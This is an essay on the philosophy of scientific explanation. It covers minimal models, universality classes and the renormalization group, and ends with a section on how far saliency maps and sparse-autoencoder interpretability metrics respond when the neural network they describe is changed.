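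Fisher's model also seems to fit Weisberg's and Strevens's definition. *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* presents their kind of reading, on which such a model explains if it correctly describes natural selection's contribution and misrepresents only factors assumed to be irrelevant, such as migration or chance changes in gene frequencies.

Rice (2019), in *Models Don't Decompose That Way*, objects that this reading assumes we can divide a model into accurate and inaccurate parts and credit each with its own contribution, which he thinks we often can't do. Water contains no hexagonal grid, for example, so the grid in the lattice gas model should count as an inaccurate part, but it also gives the model the right symmetry. The objection seems weaker for Fisher's model, where we can fairly easily separate the claim about costs from the neglect of chance.

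### Three questions about shared features

According to Goldenfeld and Kadanoff, the dancers flow as they do just because every step respects locality, conservation and symmetry. This is an explanation by common features. Batterman and Rice do not deny that the features are shared, but they think that listing them leaves three questions open:

1. Why are these features necessary for the behaviour?
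2. Why are all the other details, which differ from system to system, irrelevant to it?
3. Why do such different systems have these features in common?

A list of shared features could include some that make no difference to the behavior being explained. Water and the lattice gas both consist of separate particles, but the Navier–Stokes equations would also hold for a continuous fluid. To tell which shared features matter, we need a way to find out what happens when the others vary.

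Batterman and Rice look for this in the physics of *universality classes*, which are sets of systems that differ in detail but show the same large-scale behaviour. To find a class, physicists consider a space of possible systems and repeatedly apply a transformation that removes some of the fine detail from each. The usual way to remove detail is *coarse-graining*, which replaces groups of small parts with their sums or averages. A system that the transformation leaves unchanged is called a *fixed point*, and systems that end up at the same fixed point belong to the same class.

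### Adding random quantities in pairs

One example is the central limit theorem in probability. It says that if we add up many independent random quantities with the same distribution and a finite variance, the total, after shifting and rescaling, approximately follows the bell-shaped normal distribution. Ott (2023), in *A Note on the Renormalization Group Approach to the Central Limit Theorem*, calls the theorem the simplest case in which an argument of this kind should work.

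Suppose we start with a random quantity with mean 0 and variance 1. We add two independent copies of it, divide the sum by √2, and repeat the procedure with the result. Calvo, Cuchí and colleagues (2010) note in *Generalized Central Limit Theorem and Renormalization Group* that this procedure has the two essential ingredients of coarse-graining in physics, because it combines old variables into new ones and then changes the scale.

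One step has the following effects:

- The variance stays the same, because (1 + 1)/(√2)² = 1.
- The *skewness*, which measures how lopsided the distribution is, goes from *s* to (*s* + *s*)/(√2)³ = *s*/√2.
- The *excess kurtosis*, which measures how much heavier the distribution's tails are than a normal distribution's, goes from *k* to (*k* + *k*)/(√2)⁴ = *k*/2.

One starting point is the waiting time between clicks of a Geiger counter, which follows an exponential distribution with skewness 2 and excess kurtosis 6. We subtract the average wait and choose units in which the variance is 1. A very different starting point is a coin toss that counts as +1 for heads and −1 for tails, which has skewness 0 and excess kurtosis −2.

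| Steps | Quantities combined | Skewness, waiting time | Excess kurtosis, waiting time | Excess kurtosis, coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 | −2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.41 | 3 | −1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.5 | 0.375 | −0.125 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.06 | 0.006 | −0.002 |

After ten steps both distributions have almost the same shape. They are approaching the normal distribution, whose skewness and excess kurtosis are both 0. The normal distribution is a fixed point because adding two independent quantities that follow it and dividing by √2 gives the same distribution again.

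Jona-Lasinio, in *Renormalization Group and Probability Theory*, gives the general rule for distributions that are already close to normal. We can describe the difference from the normal distribution as a series of terms, and each step multiplies the *k*th term by

2^(1 − k/2)

For *k* = 3 this factor is 1/√2 and for *k* = 4 it is 1/2, matching the factors for skewness and kurtosis. Higher terms shrink even faster. The variance term (*k* = 2) stays the same, and the mean term (*k* = 1) grows by a factor of √2. For this reason *Renormalization Group on Wiener Space* (2026) treats the normal distribution as stable only under changes that preserve the total probability, the mean and the variance.

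This calculation meets Batterman and Rice's requirement for an explanation. We could have discovered by experiment that sums of waiting times and sums of coin tosses look alike. The calculation also explains why the variance matters and the lopsidedness of the waiting times doesn't, because each step removes some of the lopsidedness and none removes the variance.

The class does not include the distributions with infinite variance that Calvo and colleagues consider, because dividing by √2 does not produce a normal distribution for them. One example is the Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that the average of two independent copies has the same distribution as one copy. It is therefore a fixed point of a transformation that divides by 2 instead of √2, and it has its own universality class.

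### Fluids and magnets near a critical point

Each molecule in a fluid affects its neighbours, as does each atom in a magnet. This influence usually dies out over a short distance, so it makes little difference on large scales except near a *critical point*. Water reaches its critical point at 374 degrees Celsius and about 218 times atmospheric pressure, where the difference between liquid and steam disappears. An iron magnet reaches its critical point at the temperature where it loses its magnetism.

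These changes have something surprising in common. As a fluid approaches its critical temperature T_c from below, the difference in density between liquid and vapour shrinks roughly as

(T_c − T)^0.33

Fluids with very different molecules have the same exponent, although their critical temperatures differ greatly. Magnets whose atoms can point only up or down along one axis also have this exponent, but in them the shrinking quantity is the strength of the magnetism.

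Jona-Lasinio uses Freeman Dyson's simplified model of a magnet to show how the central limit theorem fails at a critical point. Each atom has a *spin*, a number that is positive if its magnetism points up and negative if it points down. Dyson's model groups the spins into pairs, the pairs into pairs of pairs, and so on. Each level adds a pull towards agreement between the spins in a block. The strength of the pull, β, is greater at lower temperatures, and a constant *c* between 1 and 2 determines how slowly the pull weakens as the blocks get larger.

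As before, we combine blocks by adding their values and dividing by √2. If the individual spins start with a normal distribution of variance 1, the variance no longer stays at 1 but approaches

1/(1 − β/β_c), where β_c = 1/*c* − 1/2

With *c* = 1.5, the critical value β_c is 1/6, or about 0.167. The variance approaches 2.5 when β is 0.10 and 25 when β is 0.16. At the critical value it grows without limit. According to *Law without law or "just" limit theorems?* (2018), this is a sign that the spins are correlated at every scale. To get a stable result, we have to divide by a larger number at each step, 2/√*c*, or about 1.63 here. The limiting distribution may or may not be normal, depending on *c*.

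This formula also gives a simple example of universality. Changing *c* changes the critical value, but halving the remaining distance to the critical value always doubles the variance. Similarly, the critical temperatures of real materials depend on their molecules, but the exponents do not.

The *renormalization group* is the general method for calculations of this kind. Kadanoff suggested that near a critical point we could treat a block of neighbouring spins as a single spin. Kenneth Wilson developed a way to remove the small-scale details in stages. At each stage, physicists replace the spins with blocks, rescale the distances so that the blocks are as close together as the original spins were, and work out how the blocks affect each other. Most of the numbers describing the original interactions shrink towards fixed values, just as skewness shrinks towards 0. A few grow, including the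 distance from the critical temperature, and the rate at which they grow determines the exponents.

A fluid fits the same scheme if we divide space into small cells and let "up" mean that a cell contains a particle and "down" that it is empty. Repeated coarse-graining takes this fluid and the up-or-down magnet to the same fixed point. The main features that remain relevant are the number of dimensions, the symmetry of the interactions and their short range. Magnets whose atoms can point in any direction have a different symmetry, and their exponents differ slightly.

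### How far the demonstrations go

Batterman and Rice apply this reasoning to the lattice gas as well. On their account, coarse-graining takes the model's hopping particles and real fluids to the same fixed point. In working out which systems reach that point, we learn that those systems share locality, conservation and symmetry. We can then use the lattice gas to study real fluids because we know it belongs to the same class.

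This is less direct than the argument for magnets. Rothman and Zaleski derive the lattice gas's equations without the renormalization group, by averaging over many particles, assuming that the flow is slow and varies gradually, and keeping the leading terms. Their derivation explains why the details of the collisions affect only the viscosity and similar numbers, so it supports Batterman and Rice's main claim, although it is not the demonstration they describe. Fisher's argument uses no coarse-graining. It shows algebraically that the number of grandchildren cancels out, but it does not test every other difference between species, and biologists had to discover separately that competition between brothers matters.

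The hardest of the three questions is why such different systems share the relevant features. Batterman and Rice think that finding the universality class also answers this question. But the calculation with random quantities shows only that a distribution needs a finite variance to be in the normal distribution's class. It doesn't show why waiting times have a finite variance, which depends on how radioactive atoms decay. Similarly, water conserves momentum because its molecules obey the laws of mechanics, whereas the lattice gas does so because its inventors chose rules that conserve momentum. Marc Lange, one of Batterman and Rice's main critics, denies that an explanation of how fluids flow has to answer this question.

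## Does a minimal model explain by resembling real systems?

Whether an explanation must account for the very features it cites is central to the dispute over minimal models, because Batterman and Rice (2014), in *Minimal Model Explanations*, rely on this requirement in arguing against common-features accounts. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Physically diverse systems, such as water, air and oil, show the same large-scale behaviour, and we want to know why.
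2. An explanation has to answer the three questions: why the shared features are necessary, why the other details are irrelevant, and why such different systems share those features.
3. A model does not answer these questions just by representing the shared features accurately.
4. A demonstration that the model and the real systems belong to the same universality class does answer them.
5. Therefore the demonstration makes the model explanatory, and the shared features do not.

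The argument separates how accurate a model must be from what makes it explanatory. Batterman and Rice can agree that the lattice gas must conserve momentum to flow like water, but they deny that sharing this property is enough for it to explain anything about water.

### One system or a shared pattern

The fact to be explained in this argument is that many different systems behave alike, which is different from how any one of them behaves. Franklin's (2018) *On the Renormalisation Group Explanation of Universality* illustrates the difference with an analogy. (Alexander Franklin, a philosopher of physics, is not the Franklin-Hall of the pigeon examples.) A traveller finds that in every house she visits, the youngest child sleeps with their head lower than their feet. One family says that this will make the boy taller, another that more blood will reach the girl's brain, and a third that it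 keeps the boy's head cool. Each answer may be a good explanation of what that family does, but all of them are compatible with the shared custom being a coincidence, so the traveller still doesn't know why all the families do it.

The two explananda have different contrasts and call for different what-if questions. If we ask why water flows as it does rather than in some other way, we want to know what would have made it flow differently. Asking why water, air and oil flow alike, rather than each in its own way, raises the question of what would have made them flow differently from one another. According to Franklin, a straightforward answer to this second question identifies something the systems have in common and shows that it is sufficient for the shared behaviour.

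### Lange's three objections

Lange (2015), in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"*, begins by noting that physicists use simple models to explain how real fluids behave but never use a real fluid to explain how a simple model behaves. Yet if the lattice gas explains the flow of water because both belong to the same universality class, water should explain the lattice gas equally well.

In *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations*, McKenna defends Batterman and Rice by denying that either the lattice gas or a real fluid explains the other. McKenna argues that the fact that so many systems flow alike is explained by the demonstration that puts them in one class. The lattice gas is just another member of that class, so there is no asymmetry to account for.

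This answers the objection, but on this reading the caricature explains nothing by itself, whereas Batterman and Rice wanted to say how a caricature can explain. McKenna allows that once we have the demonstration, we may use the model to explain what a particular fluid does. Lange's question then applies again to that fluid. Perhaps the lattice gas has priority only because it is easier to work with, which fits McKenna's remark that we prefer one system to another for contextual reasons. In that case the asymmetry comes from our needs rather than from the universality class.

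Lange next argues that the account turns into the one it was meant to replace. If water flows as it does because it belongs to a certain class, then belonging to that class is a feature it shares with the lattice gas. This feature, reaching a particular fixed point under repeated coarse-graining, is unusual, but every member of the class has it.

McKenna replies that an account can mention a common feature without being a common-features account in Batterman and Rice's sense. On such an account, a model explains because it meets some standard of accuracy. Reaching the same fixed point is not such a standard, because a modeller cannot learn from it what she has to get right. Citing the fixed point is also uninformative unless we can say how the procedure removes the details that don't matter.

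The reply fits the definition, but it makes the disagreement much smaller. Someone can think the lattice gas explains fluid behavior because it shares locality, conservation and symmetry with real fluids, and still agree that physicists first had to show that these features matter.

Lange's last objection is to premise 2. Suppose we explain how a fluid flows by citing a symmetry. People may then wonder why the fluid has that symmetry, but Lange denies that leaving this question unanswered makes our explanation incomplete. According to McKenna, we have to answer Batterman and Rice's questions before we can explain anything with the model. Without the demonstration, we could still use the lattice gas to make predictions, but for all we knew, its resemblance to a real fluid might be a mathematical coincidence and fail in the next application.

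McKenna seems right about two of the three questions. We can't rely on the lattice gas until we know which features matter and that the others don't. But we only need to know *that* water conserves momentum, which we can find out by measurement, not why water and the lattice gas both do. Lange has the stronger argument on this point. Batterman and Rice could drop the demand from premise 2 and keep most of their argument, since a list of shared features alone still wouldn't show which of them matter.

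### Apples, tomatoes and bowling balls

Povich (2016), in *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation*, thinks none of the three questions needs an answer. Apples, tomatoes and bowling balls all roll down a slope because they are roughly spherical, and a model that represents only their shape would explain this. We would have to study the physics of colour to find out why an object's colour gives it no tendency to roll, but we don't need to know that to explain the rolling. There may be no good answer to why tomatoes and bowling balls are both round. Like Lange, Povich adds that if explanations could not cite anything that itself needs explaining, hardly any explanation would succeed.

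He also doubts that the renormalization group alone could answer the three questions, because he thinks it shows *that* certain details are irrelevant but not *why*. He compares this to the cerebellum, which has more neurons than the cerebral cortex but appears to be irrelevant to consciousness. Knowing that it is irrelevant doesn't tell us why. Similarly, the renormalization group doesn't explain why water has the symmetry of the lattice gas and liquid crystals do not. To explain that, we have to look at the liquid crystals. Their molecules are often shaped like rods and give the fluid a preferred direction, so physicists have to modify the Navier–Stokes equations to describe its flow.

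Povich is right about why systems share features, but his complaint about irrelevance is less convincing. When we add random quantities in pairs, we can calculate how much of the skewness disappears at each step. This seems to explain why the skewness doesn't matter in the end, not just show that it doesn't. Povich grants that the distinction between showing that a detail is irrelevant and explaining why is blurry for the lattice gas.

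His own proposal, the *generalized ontic conception*, is a common-features account that does not require the features to be causes. A model explains by accurately representing what the explanandum depends on in the world, so that we can answer what-if questions about it. For example, Kleiber's law relates an organism's metabolic rate to its body mass, and the exponent in the law depends on the number of dimensions the organism has. Nobody could intervene to change that number, so the dependence is probably not causal, but we can still use it to work out how the exponent would have been different. In the same way, the lattice gas model shows that a fluid's flow depends on its symmetry. The renormalization group is important on this view because physicists use it to find the features that matter and to show that they do, not because it provides a different kind of explanation.

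Alexander Reutlinger argues, against Batterman, that renormalization explanations cite common features. He also thinks that these explanations are not causal, so he and Povich agree that we can reject a causal account without rejecting a common-features account. Saatsi and Reutlinger respond to philosophers who say that reductionists, who think large-scale behaviour reduces to small-scale physics, cannot make sense of the renormalization explanation of universality.

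An apple's colour obviously has no effect on how it rolls, but nobody could have seen just by looking that a fluid and a magnet would behave alike near their critical points despite their differences. Franklin observes that we can leave irrelevance implicit when it is obvious, but that demonstrating it is an important part of the explanation when it isn't. This seems to be the right response to Povich's rolling analogy. The shared features may explain the behaviour, but in surprising cases we also need some reason to believe that nothing else matters.

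### Two versions of the renormalization group

Physicists use two versions of the renormalization group, and Franklin argues that only one provides the missing reason. Both remove small-scale detail in stages, but they start from different descriptions.

The *real-space* version starts from a model of a particular kind of system, usually a magnet whose atoms sit on a grid. Each time physicists replace the atoms with blocks, new terms appear in the formula for the system's energy, so they cut the formula back to its original form before the next step. They can then calculate the magnet's exponents and show that some details of the magnet don't affect the exponents. Kadanoff, for example, showed that the exponents don't depend on how strongly an atom affects its nearest neighbours compared with the next-nearest ones.

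None of this is about fluids. Physicists can reuse the grid for a fluid by reading "up" and "down" as full and empty cells, but this is a very crude picture, because a fluid's molecules can do many things that the atoms in the magnet can't. Franklin quotes two physicists, Andrea Pelissetto and Ettore Vicari, who acknowledge this but justify using the model on the ground that fluids and magnets have the same exponents because of universality. That may be a good reason for using the model to calculate exponents, but it assumes what we wanted to explain, which is that fluids and magnets share them.

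The *field-theoretic* version starts from an *order parameter*, a quantity that is zero on one side of the critical point and not on the other. In a magnet it is the average magnetism of a small region. In a fluid it is the difference between the density of a small region and the density of the gas. Physicists treat it as a smooth quantity φ that varies from place to place, and write the energy near the critical point as

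H = ∫ [½ζ²|∇φ|² + ½θφ² + (1/4!)ηφ⁴] dᵈx

The first term depends on how sharply φ changes between neighbouring places, and the other two depend on the value of φ at each place. The numbers ζ, θ and η can differ from system to system, and *d* is the number of dimensions. The formula has no term for atoms or a grid.

A complete formula for a real substance would have more terms, with higher powers of φ. To find out whether such a term matters near the critical point, we calculate

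p − d(p − 2)/2

where *p* is the term's highest power of φ. If the result is positive, the term becomes more important as we remove small-scale detail. If it is negative, the term dies away. In three dimensions the expression simplifies to 3 − p/2.

| Highest power of φ | 3 − p/2 | As we remove detail, the term |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | grows |
| 4 | 1 | grows |
| 6 | 0 | is borderline |
| 8 | −1 | shrinks |
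| 10 | −2 | shrinks |

A more careful calculation indicates that the borderline term shrinks too, and physicists generally exclude odd powers because of the system's symmetry. That leaves only the terms already in the formula. So, at least to the accuracy of these calculations, two three-dimensional systems have the same exponents if a single number at each place describes their order parameter and their energy contains only even powers of it, no matter how their other terms differ. The remaining details are conditionally irrelevant, since they make no further difference once we have fixed the dimensions and the order parameter.

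We can also see this in the formulas for the exponents. One exponent, α, describes how the heat capacity changes near the critical point, and the first term in the formula for it is

(4 − n)(4 − d) / 2(n + 8)

where *n* is the number of components of the order parameter. It is 1 for a fluid or an up-or-down magnet and 3 for a magnet whose atoms can point in any direction. The later terms also depend only on *n* and *d*, and none of them refers to molecules.

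Franklin classifies this as an explanation by common features. The systems have the same number of dimensions and the same type of order parameter, and the theory shows that these shared features are enough to produce their common behavior. This view keeps much of both sides' positions. Batterman and Rice are right that the explanation needs this demonstration, but the demonstration is about features the systems share.

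Franklin argues that we need the calculation to show that the leftover terms are harmless, because the physicists' choice of order parameter doesn't show this. This answers a possible objection that the choice is enough by itself, since systems with the same type of order parameter get the same formula.

More seriously, physicists mostly do not know how to write down the terms that distinguish one real substance from another in the same class. Batterman describes many different systems flowing to the same fixed point, but nobody can say in detail where most real substances start. Franklin's evidence that such terms could represent physical differences comes from *crossover*. If a magnet's atoms can point in any direction but slightly prefer one axis, then as the magnet approaches its critical temperature, it behaves at first like a magnet with no preferred axis, and later like an up-or-down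 magnet. Physicists can describe this change successfully by adding a term for the preference.

So a term can correspond to a real detail of a material. But the terms involved in crossover change the magnet's behaviour because they don't die away, whereas the claim about universality concerns terms that do. The evidence for that claim is therefore indirect. Franklin accepts this and concludes that Batterman's explanation is available only in principle, while the explanation by common features already works in practice.

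### Flocks, bacteria and sandpiles

Outside the physics of critical points, it is often harder to say how anyone knows that the details don't matter. Rice (2022), in *Modeling Multiscale Patterns*, considers *active matter*, which consists of units that turn stored energy into motion. Flocks of birds, colonies of bacteria and groups of cells are examples. Tamás Vicsek and colleagues proposed a very simple model of such systems in 1995. Particles move around a flat surface, all at the same constant speed. At each step, every particle turns to a new direction:

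new direction = average direction of the particles within distance *r* + a random error

When the particles are sparse and the errors small, they form groups that head off in different directions. When the particles are dense and the errors large, they move almost at random. But when they are dense and the errors small, they all end up moving the same way, although nothing in the rule favours any direction. The magnitude of the particles' average velocity, divided by their speed, goes from about 0 when they move at random to about 1 when they move together.

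Researchers have proposed using the Vicsek model for systems ranging from large molecules and cells to fish and human crowds. These systems move and line up with their neighbours in very different ways. Rice argues that scientists therefore look for a simple model in the same universality class, rather than a mechanism that all the systems share. According to Rice, a system belongs to the Vicsek model's class only if its units propel themselves and align with those nearby, their number stays the same, and they settle on a common direction that isn't set in advance.

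Rice's argument depends on the distinction between explaining a pattern in one system and explaining why it occurs in many. Suppose one system shows a pattern because of features A and B, another because of C and D, and a third because of E and F. Each pair explains the pattern in its own system, but the pattern's occurrence in all three may depend on two further features, G and H, which are not just what the pairs have in common. In that case, we would not find G and H by describing each mechanism more abstractly until the descriptions matched, as Rice thinks Strevens and others would do.

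This is a good objection to the assumption that abstraction will always reveal a shared cause, but it is less clear that flocks are an exception. "Each unit turns to match its neighbours" looks very much like an abstract description of a cause that birds and bacteria share. Rice answers that alignment is a feature of the whole system, independent of how any particular system produces it. But Strevens and Woodward can say the same about many causes. Sophie's target can be red because of paint or coloured light, and either way its redness is a cause of her pecking. Rice also argues, more practically, that every scale of a system matters near a critical point, while most causal models are built for a narrow range of scales.

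His position is now closer to that of his critics. He says he is sympathetic to accounts on which an explanation identifies what makes a difference, whether or not that is a cause. He still objects that they assume the relevant features can be found by abstraction, and that they neglect information about what does *not* make a difference.

For active matter, some of that information comes from changing the model. Rice cites simulations from 2008 in which each particle responded to a fixed number of neighbours instead of all those within a fixed distance. The researchers concluded that both versions belong to the same class. This tests whether one detail matters in the model, but not whether it matters in real birds.

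Scientists usually decide whether two systems belong to the same class by comparing their exponents, and they can get this wrong. Vicsek and colleagues estimated two exponents for their model, 0.45 ± 0.07 and 0.35 ± 0.06, and margins that wide could hide a difference between classes. Rice describes a mistake about sandpile models. In the original 1987 model, a computer adds grains one at a time, and when a site gets too full or too steep, grains topple onto its neighbour and may start an avalanche. In 1991 S. S. Manna introduced a version in which the grains fall on randomly chosen neighbours, and said he believed it belonged to the same class. When other researchers compared more exponents, they found it did not. In figures that Rice reproduces, one exponent is 1.28 for Manna's model and 1.29 for the original, but another is 1.37 for Manna's and 1.06 for the original.

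Even if two systems' exponents matched perfectly, this would only show that the systems behave alike, which is what we want to explain. We can't explain it by saying that they belong to the same class if our only evidence for the class is that they behave alike. Franklin finds the same fault in the real-space version. The field-theoretic version avoids it because we can work out from the power of φ which terms will die away, without first measuring an exponent. Rice's evidence about flocks is mostly closer to the real-space kind. It shows that certain changes to the model's rules make no difference, but it is still largely an assumption that the same holds for real birds and bacteria.

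## Do explanations of machine-learning models change when the models change?

An engineer can change any weight in a neural network and run it again. So if someone claims to have explained what a network does, we can change the network and see whether the explanation changes too. We can rarely carry out this test on birds or fluids. Nobody can rewrite the rules by which a real bird follows its neighbours, for example.

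Philosophers who write about proportionality ask whether a cause varies with its effect, as the colour of the target varies with Sophie's pecking. This section is about whether an explanation varies with the system it describes. Suppose a program is meant to mark the part of a photograph that led a network to label it "cat", and it marks the ears. Besides asking whether the label would have been different without the ears, we can ask what the program would have marked if the network had relied on the sofa.

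The second question follows from the first. "Because of the ears" is a good explanation only if the label depends on the ears, which it wouldn't in a network that relied on the sofa. If the program marks the ears for both networks, we can't tell from its output which network we have. It may be right about the first network, but only by coincidence. If we change something that doesn't affect what the label depends on and the program marks a different part of the picture, the new mark reflects an irrelevant detail, like the exact shade of Sophie's target.

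Researchers use these tests to check for *faithfulness*, the degree to which an explanation reflects how a system actually produces its output. A program could pass both tests without being faithful, because its marks could change whenever the network changes and still fall on the wrong part of the picture every time. Faithfulness also concerns only the network, so if the network relies on the sofa to identify a cat, a faithful explanation cites the sofa, even though sofas have nothing to do with being a cat. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that even a perfectly faithful explanation of a perfectly accurate model can't show by itself how the world works, because the model may reach the right answers in a different way.

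### Saliency maps

A program that marks parts of a picture in this way produces a *saliency map*. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, class such maps as post-hoc methods, which people apply to a finished model to study how its output relates to its input. Most methods start from the *gradient*, which gives, for each pixel, how fast the score for a label would rise if the pixel became slightly brighter. Take a "network" with only two pixels, whose score is

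S = 3x₁ − x₂

The gradient is (3, −1), so brightening the first pixel raises the score and brightening the second lowers it. In interventionist terms, the gradient describes how the score would change if we changed the input very slightly.

Other methods modify the gradient, often because a plain gradient map looks noisy:

- *Gradient × input* multiplies each pixel's gradient by its brightness. If the pixels are 1 and 2, the result is (3, −2).
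- *Integrated gradients* averages the gradients along a path from a baseline picture, often a black one, to the real picture, and multiplies the average by the difference between the two. The baseline works as a contrast.
- *Guided backpropagation* computes the gradient layer by layer, but sets negative values to zero along the way.
- *GradCAM* uses the last layer that still keeps track of where things are in the picture, and gives a coarse map of regions.
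- *Guided GradCAM* multiplies the previous two maps together.

### Scrambling the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests of saliency methods. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, until all the weights were random. At each stage they compared the new saliency map with the original. They also tried randomizing a single layer while the others kept their trained weights.

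In the second test, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained another network until it had memorized more than 95% of the shuffled labels. It did no better than chance on new pictures. If a map looks the same for this network as for one trained on the correct labels, it can't be showing how pictures relate to their labels. Likewise, an explanation of medical diagnoses can't be showing how scans relate to diagnoses if it stays the same when the model is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses.

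| Method | What happened to the maps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| gradient | changed substantially | pass |
| GradCAM | changed | pass |
| guided backpropagation | almost no change when the weights were random | fail |
| guided GradCAM | almost no change when the weights were random | fail |
| gradient × input, integrated gradients | looked similar, but the signs changed | depends on the measure |

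The last row shows that the result depends heavily on how we compare two maps. When Adebayo and colleagues ignored whether a pixel counted for or against the label, the maps from integrated gradients stayed similar to the original through many stages of randomization. When they took the signs into account, the similarity fell to zero almost as soon as they had randomized the top layers. One reason the maps looked similar without the signs is that these methods multiply gradients by the picture itself, and we can still make out a bird after multiplying its picture by random numbers.

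Several of the maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using a network. Because an edge detector would also trace the outline of a bird, seeing that outline in a saliency map doesn't show that the network relied on the bird, though people will naturally read it that way.

### What the scrambling test misses

Random noise passes the test with the best possible score. A method that returned a new pattern of random dots each time would produce completely different maps after the scrambling, but its maps would have been useless before it as well. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) proves a version of this for a common measure of image similarity. Gradients in many networks look rather like noise, which may partly explain why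 some of the methods passed.

Binder and colleagues then compared the methods by covering parts of each picture with blurred patches and checking whether the network's score fell most when they covered the parts that the map had marked. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the scrambling test, did much better than the plain gradient, which had passed. Covering pixels is a more direct way than scrambling to find out which pixels a label depends on, so failing the scrambling test was not enough to reject guided backpropagation for that purpose, though its better result here does not show that it is faithful.

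Another problem is the choice of pictures. If a photograph contains one bird on a plain background, a trained network and a random one may both respond most strongly where the bird is, and a good method should then give similar maps. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) therefore uses pictures with two objects, such as a shape and a digit. One network was trained to name the shape and another to name the digit. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation both marked the object that determined the label, and both gave visibly different maps for a random network. This test is much closer to the question about the ears and the sofa, because the two trained networks differ in exactly what the map is supposed to show.

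In *Sanity Checks Revisited*, Hedström and colleagues (2023) proposed two revised versions of the original test. One uses repeated sampling to reduce the effect of noise. The other measures how complex a map is, instead of comparing maps, and checks whether the complexity rises once all the weights are random. Pure noise should fail this version because it is just as complex before the weights are randomized as after. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) keeps the principle that an explanation should respond to the model's weights, and attributes the earlier problems to details such as the order in which researchers randomize the layers.

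### Changes that should make no difference

The converse test is to change something irrelevant and check that the explanation stays the same. Suppose someone stores the brightness of our two pixels on a new scale that is always 10 higher, and subtracts 20 from the score to compensate:

S = 3x₁ − x₂ − 20

The pixels that were 1 and 2 are now 11 and 12. The score is still 1 (33 − 12 − 20), and this network gives every picture the same score as the old one did. The gradient is still (3, −1). But gradient × input has changed from (3, −2) to (33, −12), even though the score depends on the picture in the same way as before.

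Integrated gradients gives the same (33, −12) if we leave the baseline at zero, and the original (3, −2) if we move it to 10, the value of black on the new scale. The result therefore depends on the baseline, and zero no longer represents black after the change. This dependence is reasonable as long as readers of the map know which baseline was used.

Real networks can also stay much the same after what looks like a drastic change. Binder and colleagues write a partly scrambled network as

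f(x) = g(φ(x))

where φ stands for the lower layers, which keep their learned weights, and g for the upper layers, which are now random. If φ doesn't respond to the surface of a lake in the background, then f can't respond to it either, whatever g does. A faithful map should leave the lake unmarked both before and after.

Some networks also have connections that copy activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer in such a network, its scores for 1,000 possible labels were still strongly correlated with the original ones. The saliency maps also stayed largely the same, as they should have, because the network was still doing roughly what it had before. Under the original test, this similarity would count against the method.

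Whether a change in a model is relevant to an explanation depends on what we want to explain. Two networks can give the same label to every picture but compute it through different intermediate steps. If we want to know why a photograph got the label "cat" rather than "dog", the explanation can be the same for both networks, because the label depends on the same things in the photograph. The explanations should differ if we want to know how each network arrives at the label.

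### Features in a network that has learned nothing

Saliency maps concern a network's input. To describe what happens inside the network, many researchers use a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network trained to represent the first one's activations as combinations of a few features from a large set. A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. According to the *superposition hypothesis*, this happens because the network represents more features than it has units, and each feature corresponds to a pattern across many units.

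Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the method as follows. Let **x** be the list of activations in one layer. The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, computes from **x** how active each feature is, and the second half, the decoder, adds up the features' patterns in those amounts:

**x** ≈ z₁**d**₁ + z₂**d**₂ + … + zₘ**d**ₘ

Here **d**ⱼ is the pattern for feature *j* and zⱼ is its activity, which is zero for most features at any one time. In its standard form, training adjusts both halves to minimize

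(squared error of the reconstruction) + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The second term penalizes activity, and λ determines how heavily. For example, suppose **x** is (1.2, 1.6) and the available patterns are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). We can get **x** exactly by using the third pattern with activity 2, or the first two with activities 1.2 and 1.6, which total 2.8. Training therefore favours using the third pattern alone. In practice there are many more activations and features. Korznikov and colleagues used 73,728 features for a layer with 2,304 activations.

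Nobody can read that many features one by one, so researchers have a language model read passages in which a feature is active and write a short description of the feature. They then give a language model the description and a set of passages with some words marked, and ask it to pick out the passages whose marks correctly show where the feature was active. The better it does, the higher the feature's *auto-interpretability* score.

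Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied a scrambling test to these scores in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of the same models with random weights. Although the random copies can't produce sensible text, their features scored about as well as those of the trained models in many settings, especially for the larger models. As a control, the researchers fed a trained model random noise in place of words, and the scores fell to roughly the level of guessing.

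Their tentative explanation is that ordinary text already has the sparse structure the autoencoder is designed to find, since any particular word is absent from most passages. If **x** is a mixture of a few active features, multiplying it by a table of random weights gives a mixture of the same features, each with a new pattern. A feature that responds to one particular word, which is very easy to describe, can therefore survive in an untrained network.

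Guided backpropagation produced the same maps when the weights changed, but the sparse autoencoders found different features in the trained models and the random copies. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while in the random copies they mostly stayed tied to one word or a few. The scores, however, hardly changed. A high score therefore shows that someone could predict from the description when the feature is active, but not that the network learned the feature or uses it for anything. Heap and colleagues do not conclude that sparse autoencoders fail on trained models, and they mention earlier work on chess in which features from trained networks were considerably better than those from random ones.

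Korznikov and colleagues randomized the autoencoder instead of the language model. In one version they fixed the features' patterns at random values, and in another they let training move the patterns only to within about 37 degrees of where they started. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of whether editing a feature has the intended effect on the model, the restricted autoencoders scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72.

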